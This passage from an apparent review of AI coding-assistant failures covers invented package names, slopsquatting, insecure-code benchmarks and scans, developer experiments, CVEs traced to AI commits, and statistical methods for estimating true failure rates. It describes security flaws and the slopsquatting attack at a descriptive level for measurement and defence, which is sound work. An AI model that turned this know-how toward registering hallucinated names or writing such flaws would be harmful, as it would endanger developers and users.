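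In two of the three task sets, more than a third of the sampled cases counted as imaginary features came from unclear tasks, not from the model inventing something. For example, a task might mention a "dataset" without specifying its format, so the model might write code for a table when the test supplies a different kind of object.

The paper's abstract reports non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, but it is unclear whether the lower figure is a share of responses or of errors. A table in the paper also gives 8.1% as the share of GPT-4's errors that involved imaginary features. Since 77% of GPT-4's answers to those tasks ran without an error, that would be only about 2% of its responses.

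Researchers can check whether a package exists by looking up its name in a registry, the public catalogue from which developers install libraries. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. But a package and the module inside it can have different names. A program that uses the package PyYAML contains the line `import yaml`, so someone who looks for a package called `yaml` may wrongly record it as invented.

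*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) corrected errors of this kind. Earlier versions of the study compared names with old package lists and treated module names as package names. The November 2026 version checked the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and checked when each package was created. Measured invention rates fell by about a fifth for every model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new checks removed 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions. Of these, 189 were correct imports, 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them, and 44 were names that no registry would accept.

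### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models invent packages. They gave 16 models two sets of requests, one taken from Stack Overflow questions and the other written by a language model from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, and 440,445 of the 2.23 million package names they gave (19.7%) did not exist.

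The 19.7% depends heavily on the choice of models, because 13 of the 16 were open models. These averaged 21.7%, compared with 5.2% for the three commercial GPT models. The figure also includes names that never appeared in the code. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so the team also asked each model which packages its code needed, and separately which packages the original task would need. These questions imitate a developer asking for help after an error, but a model may be more likely to invent names when asked for a list.

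Many of the invented package names recurred. The team reran 500 requests that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and did not reappear at all in 39%.

Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. None of these models is among today's strongest. The table's last column excludes refusals, which here include empty answers and others without usable code.

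| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of all answers with an invention | Share of non-refused answers with an invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer. It refused 31.5% of the requests, and those empty answers can't contain invented packages. When refusals are excluded, its per-answer rate ranks in the middle.

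Churilov concludes that the newer models are at about the level of the commercial models from 2024, but they could be better or worse than that. Churilov took package names only from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages, so the two sets of rates measure slightly different behaviour. The requests had also been public since January 2025, and the newer models may have seen them in training. The firmer result is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, did about as well as the commercial ones.

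The rate also varies with the source of the request. Across the five models, 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions were inventions when the requests came from Stack Overflow, and 4.8% to 5.4% when a language model had written them. A request based on one package's description may lead a model to guess that package's name. All five models invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that rates depend on the programming language, the size of the model and how specific the request is.

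Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2% of the packages it named across four languages, and 49.1% of those in Rust. The overall figure was 21.9% when averaged per request, which gives an answer naming ten packages no more weight than an answer naming one.

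### When someone registers an invented name

Trying to install an invented package normally causes an error. But anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm, so an attacker can find names that models often invent, register them and upload harmful code. The developer's install command then succeeds and runs the attacker's code. This attack is called slopsquatting. Names that models invent repeatedly are the most useful to an attacker, and Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented.

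Few invented package names seem to have been registered so far. Of the 2,282 in Churilov's study, 25 (1.1%) had been registered after about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

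Counts based on a simple lookup also miss invented names that someone has since registered as real packages. Churilov avoided this by comparing each package's date with the date of the model's answer.

### What agents catch and what they miss

Coding agents that run their own code can fix many invented functions and packages before a developer sees them, but there is little direct evidence of how many. *Slopsquatting: When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages*, from the security company TrendAI, compared plain models with coding agents on 100 tasks. The plain models usually invented no package names, but sometimes produced two to four when a request combined several unfamiliar libraries. The agents roughly halved the rate, but still invented one or two names on the same difficult requests. TrendAI credits step-by-step reasoning and live web searches for the improvement, so the comparison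 doesn't isolate the effect of running the code.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested one round of repair by giving OpenAI's o3-mini the faulty code and the type checker's messages. On a set of data-science tasks, repair with Pyright's messages raised the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without an error from 76.8% to 82.1%, but raised the share that passed the tests only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Most of the programs that newly ran still gave wrong results, so repair can replace an invented feature with a logic error that is harder to notice. On another set of tasks, repair hardly reduced the share of errors that came from invented features. These figures probably understate what agents can do, because agents can make many repair attempts and newer models are much better at fixing code.

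Some inventions survive because no test reaches them. In this made-up example, the program sends a report and is supposed to save it for later if the connection fails:

```python
try:
    upload(report)
except ConnectionError:
    queue.retry_later(report)
```

If `retry_later` doesn't exist, the program works until the first lost connection. A type checker could find the mistake before then if it knows what kind of object `queue` is.

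Invented values are harder to catch than invented functions because a compiler checks names, but not whether a web address or checksum is correct. Many programs also ignore settings they don't recognise, so an invented line in a configuration file may have no visible effect. The false OpenSSL checksum that Tufano and colleagues found, for example, reached a commit. They labelled it an invalid fixed value, a type that also includes placeholders, and found nine such values in 230 commits (3.9%) and five in 453 chat exchanges (1.1%). Non-existing functions were more common in the chats. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that developers and their tools remove invented functions early and miss invented values.

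### Comparing the figures

The other figures for inventions are percentages of different things. Nonexistent functions and attributes account for 6.5% of the fixes and 10.4% of the chat exchanges in which Tufano and colleagues confirmed an AI mistake. Zhang and colleagues' 0.6% is a share of closed bug-tracker reports about the tools themselves, and Gao and colleagues' 12.5% (9 of 72) is a share of research papers. Churilov's 2.2% to 3.4% is a share of answers, so it comes closest to how often a developer would encounter an invented package, but it applies only to those five models and those requests, with no agent to check the code.

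## Why counts of insecure code disagree

Developers rarely complain about insecure code. It makes up 1.7% of the bug reports about coding tools, and it isn't among the main failures that researchers found in fixes, chats and session logs. Yet in tests designed to reveal it, recent models produce working but insecure code in 13% to more than 60% of their answers.

Developers seldom complain about insecure code, because it works. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild the part of a Java program that imports archives of data files. Kimi-K3 tested its code with 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden tests of whether the import worked, but failed all four hidden security tests. Its code read each file with `new Yaml().load(text)`, which lets an uploaded file make the program create objects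 of an attacker's choosing. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the same command. A developer importing ordinary archives would see no difference between the safe and unsafe versions.

Researchers have to search for insecure code. They give models risky tasks, scan public code, watch people program, and trace published vulnerabilities back to whoever wrote the code. Each method examines different code, so the counts can differ widely even for the same model.

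### Tests that invite a mistake

The best-known early figure comes from Pearce and colleagues, who in 2021 gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks in which it was easy to make a security mistake. About 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. That rate applies to risky tasks, and most programming tasks offer no opportunity for such a mistake.

Veracode has run a similar test since 2025. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. Each task is to write a function that has both a safe and an unsafe solution. The instructions don't mention security, and Veracode's own scanner checks the answer.

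The average pass rate rose from 56% in July 2026 to 62% in October. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, at 73%. Veracode (2026) gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, so the best score has risen by only one point since then. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) lists pass rates by type of flaw.

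| Flaw | What goes wrong | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Code uses an outdated method of encryption | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | Database runs a user's text as a command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | Web page runs a script hidden in a user's text | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | A user's text adds false entries to a log | 12% | 12.6% |

The textbook database query shown earlier is an example of SQL injection, a flaw that models now usually avoid. A test's overall result depends heavily on which flaws it includes. The four October rates average 50%, but they average 63% without log injection, and the top two rows alone average 86%.

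Vonk points out that this 50% doesn't match the 62% headline. The headline may cover only the newest models, while the breakdowns cover a larger group. That is more likely than unequal numbers of tasks, because the spring version had the same number for each flaw. Veracode's July figures have the same problem, since coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, which can hardly combine to make 56%. Veracode also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the six-point rise may come from adding stronger models.

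Other researchers run the finished code and attack it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on CWEval, a set of 119 short functions, and collected 100 answers per function from each model. Among the newest flagship models, the share of answers that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every family, the newest flagship wrote more secure working code than the oldest one tested.

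Some flaws persisted or got worse. Nearly all the working code for the log-injection tasks was insecure, which matches Veracode's scanner results. A typical answer wrote `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"` to the log without removing line breaks from the message, so an attacker could add a line that looked like a separate entry. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also wrote less secure search code than their predecessors. The newer models' code treated the user's search text as a pattern instead of plain words, and an attacker can write a pattern that overloads the computer.

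GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but vulnerable code for 64% of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' test, compared with 13% on CWEval. In Wu and colleagues' test, its code worked in 89% of the tasks but was both working and secure in only 25%.

The choice of tasks probably explains most of this difference. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, so a programmer had already made the mistake in every case, and they favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects. Preventing many of these vulnerabilities also depended on knowing a policy that the task didn't state, such as which data a user may see. Across six models, 34% of answers were working and secure when the danger was a memory error, which careful programmers routinely prevent, compared with 0.7% when the danger was exposing private information.

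Counts of insecure code also depend on how the request is worded. Wu and colleagues reran the tasks with one added sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers that both worked and were secure rose from 25% to 46%, while the share that worked hardly changed.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) shows that results for the same group of models vary between tests. The strongest closed models of October 2026 gave working and secure answers on 73–75% of CWEval tasks, but on only 56–59% of BaxBench tasks, which ask for complete server programs.

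Comparisons between programming languages can also mislead when the mix of flaws tested differs. In Wu and colleagues' test, 30% of C answers worked and were secure, compared with 18% of Java answers, but nearly all the C tasks involved memory errors, the type that models handle best. Veracode's test uses the same mix of flaws in each language, and Java still came last in October, at 31% compared with 57% to 64% for the others.

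### Scans of public code

Scans of public projects examine code that developers kept, including code with no obvious security role. Fu and colleagues examined Python and JavaScript snippets on GitHub that developers had generated with Copilot and two other tools. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of these snippets had a security weakness.

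A larger scan found a lower rate. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for comments crediting ChatGPT, Copilot, Tabnine or Amazon CodeWhisperer and found 82,413 possible files. They analysed 7,703, and 12.1% had at least one weakness that the scan could detect, as *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports. The rate is probably lower because the two teams selected and checked the code differently. Length doesn't explain it, since a whole file usually has more room for a flaw than a snippet.

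These scans cover only code that someone labelled as AI-written. *LLMVul* (2026), a collection of AI-written C and C++ functions, searched about 321,000 commits for such labels with up to 47 text patterns, and 7,018 (2.2%) matched. As in CodeRabbit's study, the unlabelled code can't serve as a clean human comparison group, because some of it may also be AI-written.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used software that estimates whether code is AI-written from its style and structure, without relying on labels. In the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, AI-written code was concentrated in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. AI-written files could have few flaws just because developers gave the risky work to people, so researchers comparing AI and human code need to match the kind of work. The same caution applies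 to Baumann and colleagues' finding that agents' commits introduced about four times as many scanner findings per line as people's.

### How scanner errors change the result

A scanner's mistakes have different effects on different collections of code. Suppose a scanner catches 80% of unsafe files and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The table shows its results for 10,000 files from ordinary projects, where 2% are unsafe, and for 10,000 answers from a targeted test, where 40% are unsafe. All the numbers are invented.

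| | Ordinary projects | Targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe files | 200 | 4,000 |
| Unsafe files flagged | 160 | 3,200 |
| Safe files flagged by mistake | 490 | 300 |
| All files flagged | 650 (6.5%) | 3,500 (35%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 91% |

In the ordinary projects, three out of four alarms are false, and the scanner reports more than three times as many unsafe files as there are. In the targeted test, the same scanner slightly undercounts unsafe files because it misses more of them than it wrongly flags. Even if it caught every unsafe file in the ordinary projects, 490 of its 690 alarms would still be false.

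False alarms can also hide differences between groups, as they may have in CodeRabbit's comparison. If 4% of AI-written files and 2% of human-written files were unsafe, this scanner would flag 8.0% and 6.5%, so the ratio would appear to be about 1.2 instead of 2.

Real scanners can miss far more than this invented one. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test of Copilot's code in which the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the code found it in 74%. CodeQL therefore missed three-quarters of the weak samples, even if all its alarms were correct. Mousavi and colleagues tried an automatic tool on their own material, found that it missed the relevant mistakes, and had two people review every program instead.

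The 12.1% from Schreiber and Tippe's scan could therefore be too high or too low. To find out which, someone would have to check a random sample of the flagged files and another of the files that passed.

### Experiments with people

Tests and scans don't show whether a developer would have written safer code without an assistant. To find out, researchers assign some people to work with an assistant and others to work without one.

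*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 people using an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model with 14 working without one. Two-thirds of participants were undergraduates. The tasks included encrypting text, adding a student to a database, and opening files only from a permitted folder. People with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often in four of the five tasks analysed. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

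The control group was so small that one person could change its results by seven percentage points, although the researchers adjusted for experience and security training. They dropped a sixth task, which asked participants to display a user's text in a browser, because many people used a pop-up message, which avoided the security problem.

Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their 58 students wrote a linked list (a basic way of storing data) in C, and those using Codex produced at most 10% more critical security bugs. The language may be part of the reason, since Perry and colleagues also got mixed results on their only C task. Sandoval's students also used a less powerful version of Codex.

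In a more recent experiment, Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professional Java developers each complete one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and a different one without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account through Google's login service.

None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, none of the connection code checked that the server's security certificate belonged to the intended server. Because every program failed, the pass rate can't show whether Copilot helped or harmed. The rates of individual mistakes were also similar. In the connection task, 19 of 22 people without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version.

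Copilot raised the number of working Gmail programs from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22. Every working program in both groups was insecure, so the group with Copilot produced twice as many insecure working programs. Someone responsible for a company's security would care about that increase even though the rate didn't change.

Few participants noticed the problems. They described 8 of the 44 solutions written without Copilot as insecure, and 3 of the 44 written with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had told everyone that they would check security, so developers doing ordinary work would probably notice even fewer problems. Only two participants raised security in their requests to Copilot on their own initiative.

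Copilot corrected many of the mistakes when asked. The researchers later went back to 38 of the chats and asked it to improve the code according to "security best practices". It fixed the encryption version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing certificate check in 42%, but did not fix several flaws in the Gmail programs.

All these experiments used models that are now old, so they are better evidence of how people work with assistants than of how secure the code assistants write today is.

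### Vulnerabilities traced to AI

Serious flaws found in published software often get a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for entries in which AI-written code introduced the flaw. By March 24, 2026, it had scanned 46,831 security advisories going back to May 2025 and found 78 such entries, 43 of which it rated high or critical in severity.

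According to Starlog, the method uses software to search a project's history for the commit that introduced the flaw and check that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a tag naming the tool as co-author. A language model then judges whether the AI-written change caused the flaw.

Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, which probably understates the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, which is normally the starting point for tracing a flaw to its origin. If the tracker could trace only those, the figure would be about 0.7%. Many AI-written commits also aren't labeled as AI-written. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count, then 74, was a lower bound. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an agent program that appears to be largely AI-written. It has more than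 300 security advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. From projects like this, he estimated that the true total was 5 to 10 times higher, or roughly 400 to 800.

The tracker is also more likely to count flaws from tools that tag their commits. Eight of the ten most recent entries on its page name Claude Code, which adds a tag by default. Five of the ten are flaws in OpenClaw, so a few people looking for flaws in one popular project can noticeably change the total.

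Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports 6 AI-linked entries in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The increase may reflect more AI-written code, more labeling of it, or more people searching it for flaws, so it doesn't show that AI-written code became less secure. Khosravani and Mockus traced ordinary bugs in a similar way and found that AI commits preceded human bug fixes less often than expected by chance. They suggest that developers give agents a lot of repair and maintenance work, which could hide a higher rate of mistakes on other tasks.

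### More flaws written or more flaws found

The number of published vulnerabilities has risen much faster than the number traced to AI-written code. In November 2026, Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by the middle of the month. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI.

AI can raise this total by writing flawed code or by finding flaws in code that people wrote years ago. The second is a detection effect, meaning that the count rises because people search harder. SRLabs' *ai verification bottleneck* cites a project in which Anthropic validated more than 500 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. If all of them entered the public records, the year's total would rise by more than 500 even if no one had written any new insecure code.

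The Georgia Tech figures give a rough idea of how much of the surge AI-written code could explain. If the true number for March was ten times the 35 confirmed cases, and it stayed at 350 a month from January to mid-November, AI-written code would account for about 3,700 entries. That is at most about 7% of the total's increase of more than 50,000 from 2025. But confirmed cases were more than doubling each month in early 2026, and if that continued, the share could be much larger.

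The detection effect is therefore probably the main reason for the surge, but these figures can't prove it. Clubic also reports that attackers exploited about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before. The number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too, so the new records can't all be trivial, though AI may also have helped attackers exploit old flaws.

Whatever the cause, the total can't measure how insecure AI-written code is. It mixes human and AI code of all ages and leaves out flaws that nobody has found. It could even fall while new code got worse, if people searched less for flaws.

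### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Best measure |
|---|---|
| How often does a model make a security mistake when a task invites one? | Targeted tests that attack the finished code |
| How much of the AI-labelled code in public projects has a detectable weakness? | Repository scans, with a sample checked by hand |
| Does an assistant change how secure people's code is, or how secure they think it is? | Experiments that assign people at random |
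| What is the smallest number of published vulnerabilities that AI-written code has caused? | CVE entries traced to AI commits |

None of these counts shows how often AI-written code in everyday work is insecure, which is what most people want to know. A targeted test could help estimate that rate if researchers also knew how often ordinary tasks involve a risky choice. If one task in 20 did, and a model chose wrongly in 40% of those, 2% of all its tasks would end in insecure code. A test that found 40% and a careful scan that found 2% would then both be correct about the same model.

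To make the other measures comparable, researchers would need to take AI and human changes from the same projects, match them by language and kind of work, and search both equally hard for flaws. They would also need to know who wrote each change without relying on developers' labels, and to report flaws per change or per line as well as totals. An experiment could then use the same tasks and security checks, so that any remaining difference would more likely come from the assistant than from the counting method.

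## How to collect failure data and estimate true frequencies

A team that logs its work with an AI coding assistant can estimate how many failures nobody reported, which the public catalogues can't show. To do so, it has to check a random sample of its work, including work nobody complained about, and then allow for labelling mistakes and chance variation in the sample. Researchers can use the same method on public sessions or pull requests.

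### What to count

The team should start with a question that has a clear denominator, such as "In what share of last quarter's sessions did the agent break an explicit instruction?" The denominator here is the number of sessions. For a question about insecure code, the number of merged changes would probably be better, because merged code is what reaches users.

The team also needs a rule for mistakes that lead to other mistakes. Suppose an agent misunderstands a bug, edits the wrong file, runs the tests in the wrong folder and then misreads the results. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends basing the main count on the first mistake that materially reduced the agent's chance of success. Counting every mistake would give long sessions too much weight, since an agent can keep making mistakes for hours after the first one. Labellers can note the later mistakes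 separately.

Labellers can check that they have found the right mistake by asking whether the later trouble could still have happened in the same way if the agent had got that step right. If they can't tell from the log, they should record the cause as unknown.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should be a random selection from all sessions or changes. Jarmak recommends including apparent successes, because a sample of known failures contains only what the existing checks catch.

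A simple random sample may contain very few rare failures. In Jarmak's example, 20 of every 1,000 items are clear defects, so a sample of 100 contains about two. A labeller who misses one of the two will appear to miss half of all defects. The usual solution is to sample more heavily from groups where failures are likely, then weight each group's results by its actual share of all items when estimating the overall rate.

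Suppose developers complained in 100 of a team's 1,000 sessions. Reviewers examine 50 sessions with a complaint and find a failure in 45 (90%), then examine 50 without a complaint and find a failure in 9 (18%). Pooling the two groups gives a failure rate of 54%, which is far too high because sessions with a complaint make up half the sample but only a tenth of all sessions. Applying 90% to the 100 sessions with a complaint and 18% to the 900 without gives an estimate of 90 + 162 = 252 sessions with a failure, or about 25%. Almost two-thirds of those 252 sessions had no complaint.

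Reviewers need to run the code, try unusual inputs and look for security weaknesses, because reading the conversations isn't enough to find these failures. They should do this before they learn whether the developer complained, so that they search equally hard in conversations with and without complaints.

For each failure, they could fill in a record like this one, which uses the `is_local` function from earlier and otherwise invented details.

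| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Session 417, from the group without complaints |
| Tool and model | Agent version 4.2, with the model version released in October |
| Date, language and task | November 12, 2026; Python; new feature |
| Symptom | Function returns `False` for the computer's own network name |
| Cause | Unknown |
| Severity | Two hours of repair, no lasting damage |
| Reported by the developer | No |

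Records need separate version numbers for the tool and the model, because a company can update either one without the other. Without dates and versions, nobody can tell whether a change in the failure rate came from a new model or from a new kind of work.

### Labelling the failures

Two people should label each failure independently and measure their agreement before they discuss their labels. They should label the symptom, cause and severity separately, since people agree on some of these much more often than on others.

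Jarmak suggests reading about a hundred logs to develop the list of failure types, but points out that this first reading can't give a reliable estimate of how common each type is. Once the list is settled, the team should count each type in a separate sample. If it later changes a type's definition, it has to measure agreement on that type again.

Using existing labels, such as the "bug" tag in an issue tracker, saves time, but the labels can be inaccurate. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked 7,401 resolved issue reports from five Java projects and found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were something else, such as requests for new features or corrections to documentation. Because of these mistakes, 39% of the files that a researcher would have marked as defective had never had a bug.

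*On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2020) reports that a later study independently confirmed these results, and that wrong tags affect any research that uses such trackers to study defects. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) notes that some newer studies consider the problem less serious for software that predicts where bugs will occur. Such software can still work when some labels are wrong, but counting feature requests as bugs makes the bug count too high.

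Checking labels by hand is slow. Herzig and colleagues spent about four minutes on each inspection, or 725 hours in total. To save time, the second labeller read only the 3,093 reports that the first had marked as wrongly filed. The two agreed on 89% of these (the paper gives 94%). But nobody rechecked the reports that the first labeller had accepted, so the true number of wrong tags could be higher. The second labeller may also have been more inclined to find mistakes, since the first had already marked every one of these reports as wrongly filed.

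*Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) proposes a better procedure, in which two experts independently label every report filed as a bug, using the discussion and the code change. If they disagree, a panel that includes at least one new person decides, without knowing who gave which label. When there is doubt, the report stays classified as a bug. A team studying AI failures could copy most of this, but should add an "unclear" label, because counting every doubtful case as a failure would inflate the total.

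Published results should give counts as well as percentages, such as "31 of 400 sessions (7.8%)", and the number of sessions that reviewers could not judge. Tang and colleagues also released their labels and the code that produced their results, so other researchers can recalculate the percentages with a different denominator.

### Estimating unreported failures

After reviewers check a random sample, the team can see what fraction of each type of failure developers had reported. It can then divide the number of reports of each type by that fraction to reverse the distortion described by the reporting formula in the first section.

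Suppose developers reported 530 failures in 4,000 sessions, and reviewers then examined 400 of those sessions, chosen at random. All the numbers are invented.

| Failure type | Reports from all sessions | Failures found by reviewers | Of those, already reported | Reporting probability | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken instruction | 360 | 48 | 36 | 75% | 480 |
| Logic error | 160 | 64 | 16 | 25% | 640 |
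| Insecure code | 10 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 200 |

Broken instructions make up 68% of the reports but 36% of the estimated failures. The share of logic errors rises from 30% to 48%, making them the most common type, and the share of insecure code rises from 2% to 15%.

The estimate for insecure code is very unstable. If developers had reported two of the 20 cases instead of one, the reporting probability would be 10% and the estimated total would fall from 200 to 100. If they had reported none, the team couldn't have calculated a total, because it would have had to divide by zero. With one case reported out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the reporting probability is about 0.9% to 24%, so the total could be anywhere from about 42 to more than 1,100. The same calculation for broken instructions gives a range of about 420 to 590.

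For insecure code, the team would do better to ignore the reports. The reviewers found 20 cases in a tenth of the sessions, which also suggests a total of 200. If the cases are independent, the interval is only about 120 to 310. Dividing by the reporting probability is most useful when developers report a type of failure fairly often and the reports cover much more work than the reviewers can check, such as a whole year. The team then has to assume that developers' reporting habits stayed the same all year.

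Reviewers miss failures too. If they tend to find the same obvious failures that developers report, the estimated reporting probabilities will be too high and the estimated totals too low.

Researchers found similar distortions in records of ordinary bugs long before AI assistants existed. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) compared all the fixed bugs in several projects with those whose fixes researchers could find in the code. To find a fix, researchers usually need a commit message that mentions the bug's number, and developers often leave the number out. For the Apache web server, only 686 of 1,383 fixed bugs were linked to a commit.

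Bird and colleagues found that developers had linked 63% of minor bugs to their fixes, but only 15% of "blockers", which stop other work. They had expected developers to link serious bugs more carefully. A study of only the linked bugs would make minor bugs look about four times as common, relative to blockers, as they really were. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) calls this problem linkage bias.

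Whether a bug was linked also depended on who fixed it. In the office program OpenOffice, the typical person who fixed a linked bug had already fixed 219 others, compared with 149 for all fixed bugs. Someone studying only the linked bugs could wrongly conclude that experienced developers cause more bugs.

Dividing the Apache counts by 63% and 15% would correct them, because the tracker listed every fixed bug, including those missing from the linked set. Bird and colleagues cite research showing that researchers can properly correct for selection only when they know how it worked. No tracker lists every AI coding failure, so a team has to check a random sample to find out what is missing.

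### Correcting for wrong labels

A team with thousands of failures will probably use a model judge, a language model that labels failures in place of a person. Even a good judge makes mistakes, and these can shift the percentage reported for each type of failure.

To correct for this, the team needs to know the judge model's sensitivity and specificity for each failure type. Sensitivity is the share of failures of that type that the model gives that label. Specificity is the share of all other failures that the model doesn't give that label. The team can estimate both by having people label a sample that the model has also labelled.

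The observed share then has two parts, correct labels and false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for model judges and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

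In an invented example, a model labels 18% of failures as logic errors, with a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.79, or about 16.5%. Out of 1,000 failures, about 165 would then be logic errors. The model would correctly label about 138 of those and mislabel about 42 other failures as logic errors, for a total of 180, or 18% of the 1,000.

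*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw percentages are too high for rare outcomes and too low for common ones. With the error rates above, false alarms and missed cases cancel out when a failure type's true share is about 24%. Below that, false alarms outnumber missed cases, as they did for the security scanner in ordinary projects.

This correction requires the model's sensitivity and specificity, not just its overall accuracy. In SWE-chat, for example, a model classified about 46% of prompts as pushback, and it was right about 79% of the time on a test sample. If its sensitivity was 0.75 and its specificity 0.85, the true share would be about 52%. If its sensitivity was 0.85 and its specificity 0.75, the true share would be about 35%. Both combinations imply an accuracy close to 79%, so accuracy alone can't distinguish between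 them.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because people can hand-check only so many cases. Suppose the model labelled 1,000 failures, and the team estimated its sensitivity from 100 hand-checked logic errors and its specificity from 100 other failures. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a confidence interval of about 10% to 22% for the true share of logic errors. An interval that ignored labelling mistakes would be misleadingly narrow, at 16% to 20%.

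Most of the extra width comes from the uncertain specificity, so this team should spend any additional time checking failures that are not logic errors. Lee and colleagues recommend first hand-checking a small number of each kind, such as ten, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks.

The formula becomes unreliable when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) calls the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, *J*. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and one that labels at random has a *J* of 0. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the numerator. When Fiedler had the model Mistral Large judge another model's answers to biology questions, *J* was only 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share would become an error of about 11 points in the estimate.

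A judge's *J* can also differ between the systems it assesses. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when judging a second model's answers to the same biology questions. Fiedler found a case in biology where using one set of error rates for both models made the better model appear clearly worse. A team comparing two coding agents, or editor sessions with command-line sessions, should therefore hand-check a sample from each.

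Fiedler got steadier results with PPI++, a method that starts with the share people found in the hand-checked sample and adjusts it using the model's labels. If people labeled 15% of that sample as logic errors, and the model labeled 17% of the sample and 18% of the full set as logic errors, the simplest version of the method gives 15% + (18% − 17%) = 16%. The hand-checked sample must represent the full set, so a team can't add extra rare failures to it without reweighting them.

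The formula for the true share sometimes gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its specificity was 0.968. At that specificity, any observed share below 3.2% would give a negative result. For a rare type of coding failure, a negative result would mean that false alarms alone could explain every label, and people would have to read the cases themselves.

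### How much chance can change a percentage

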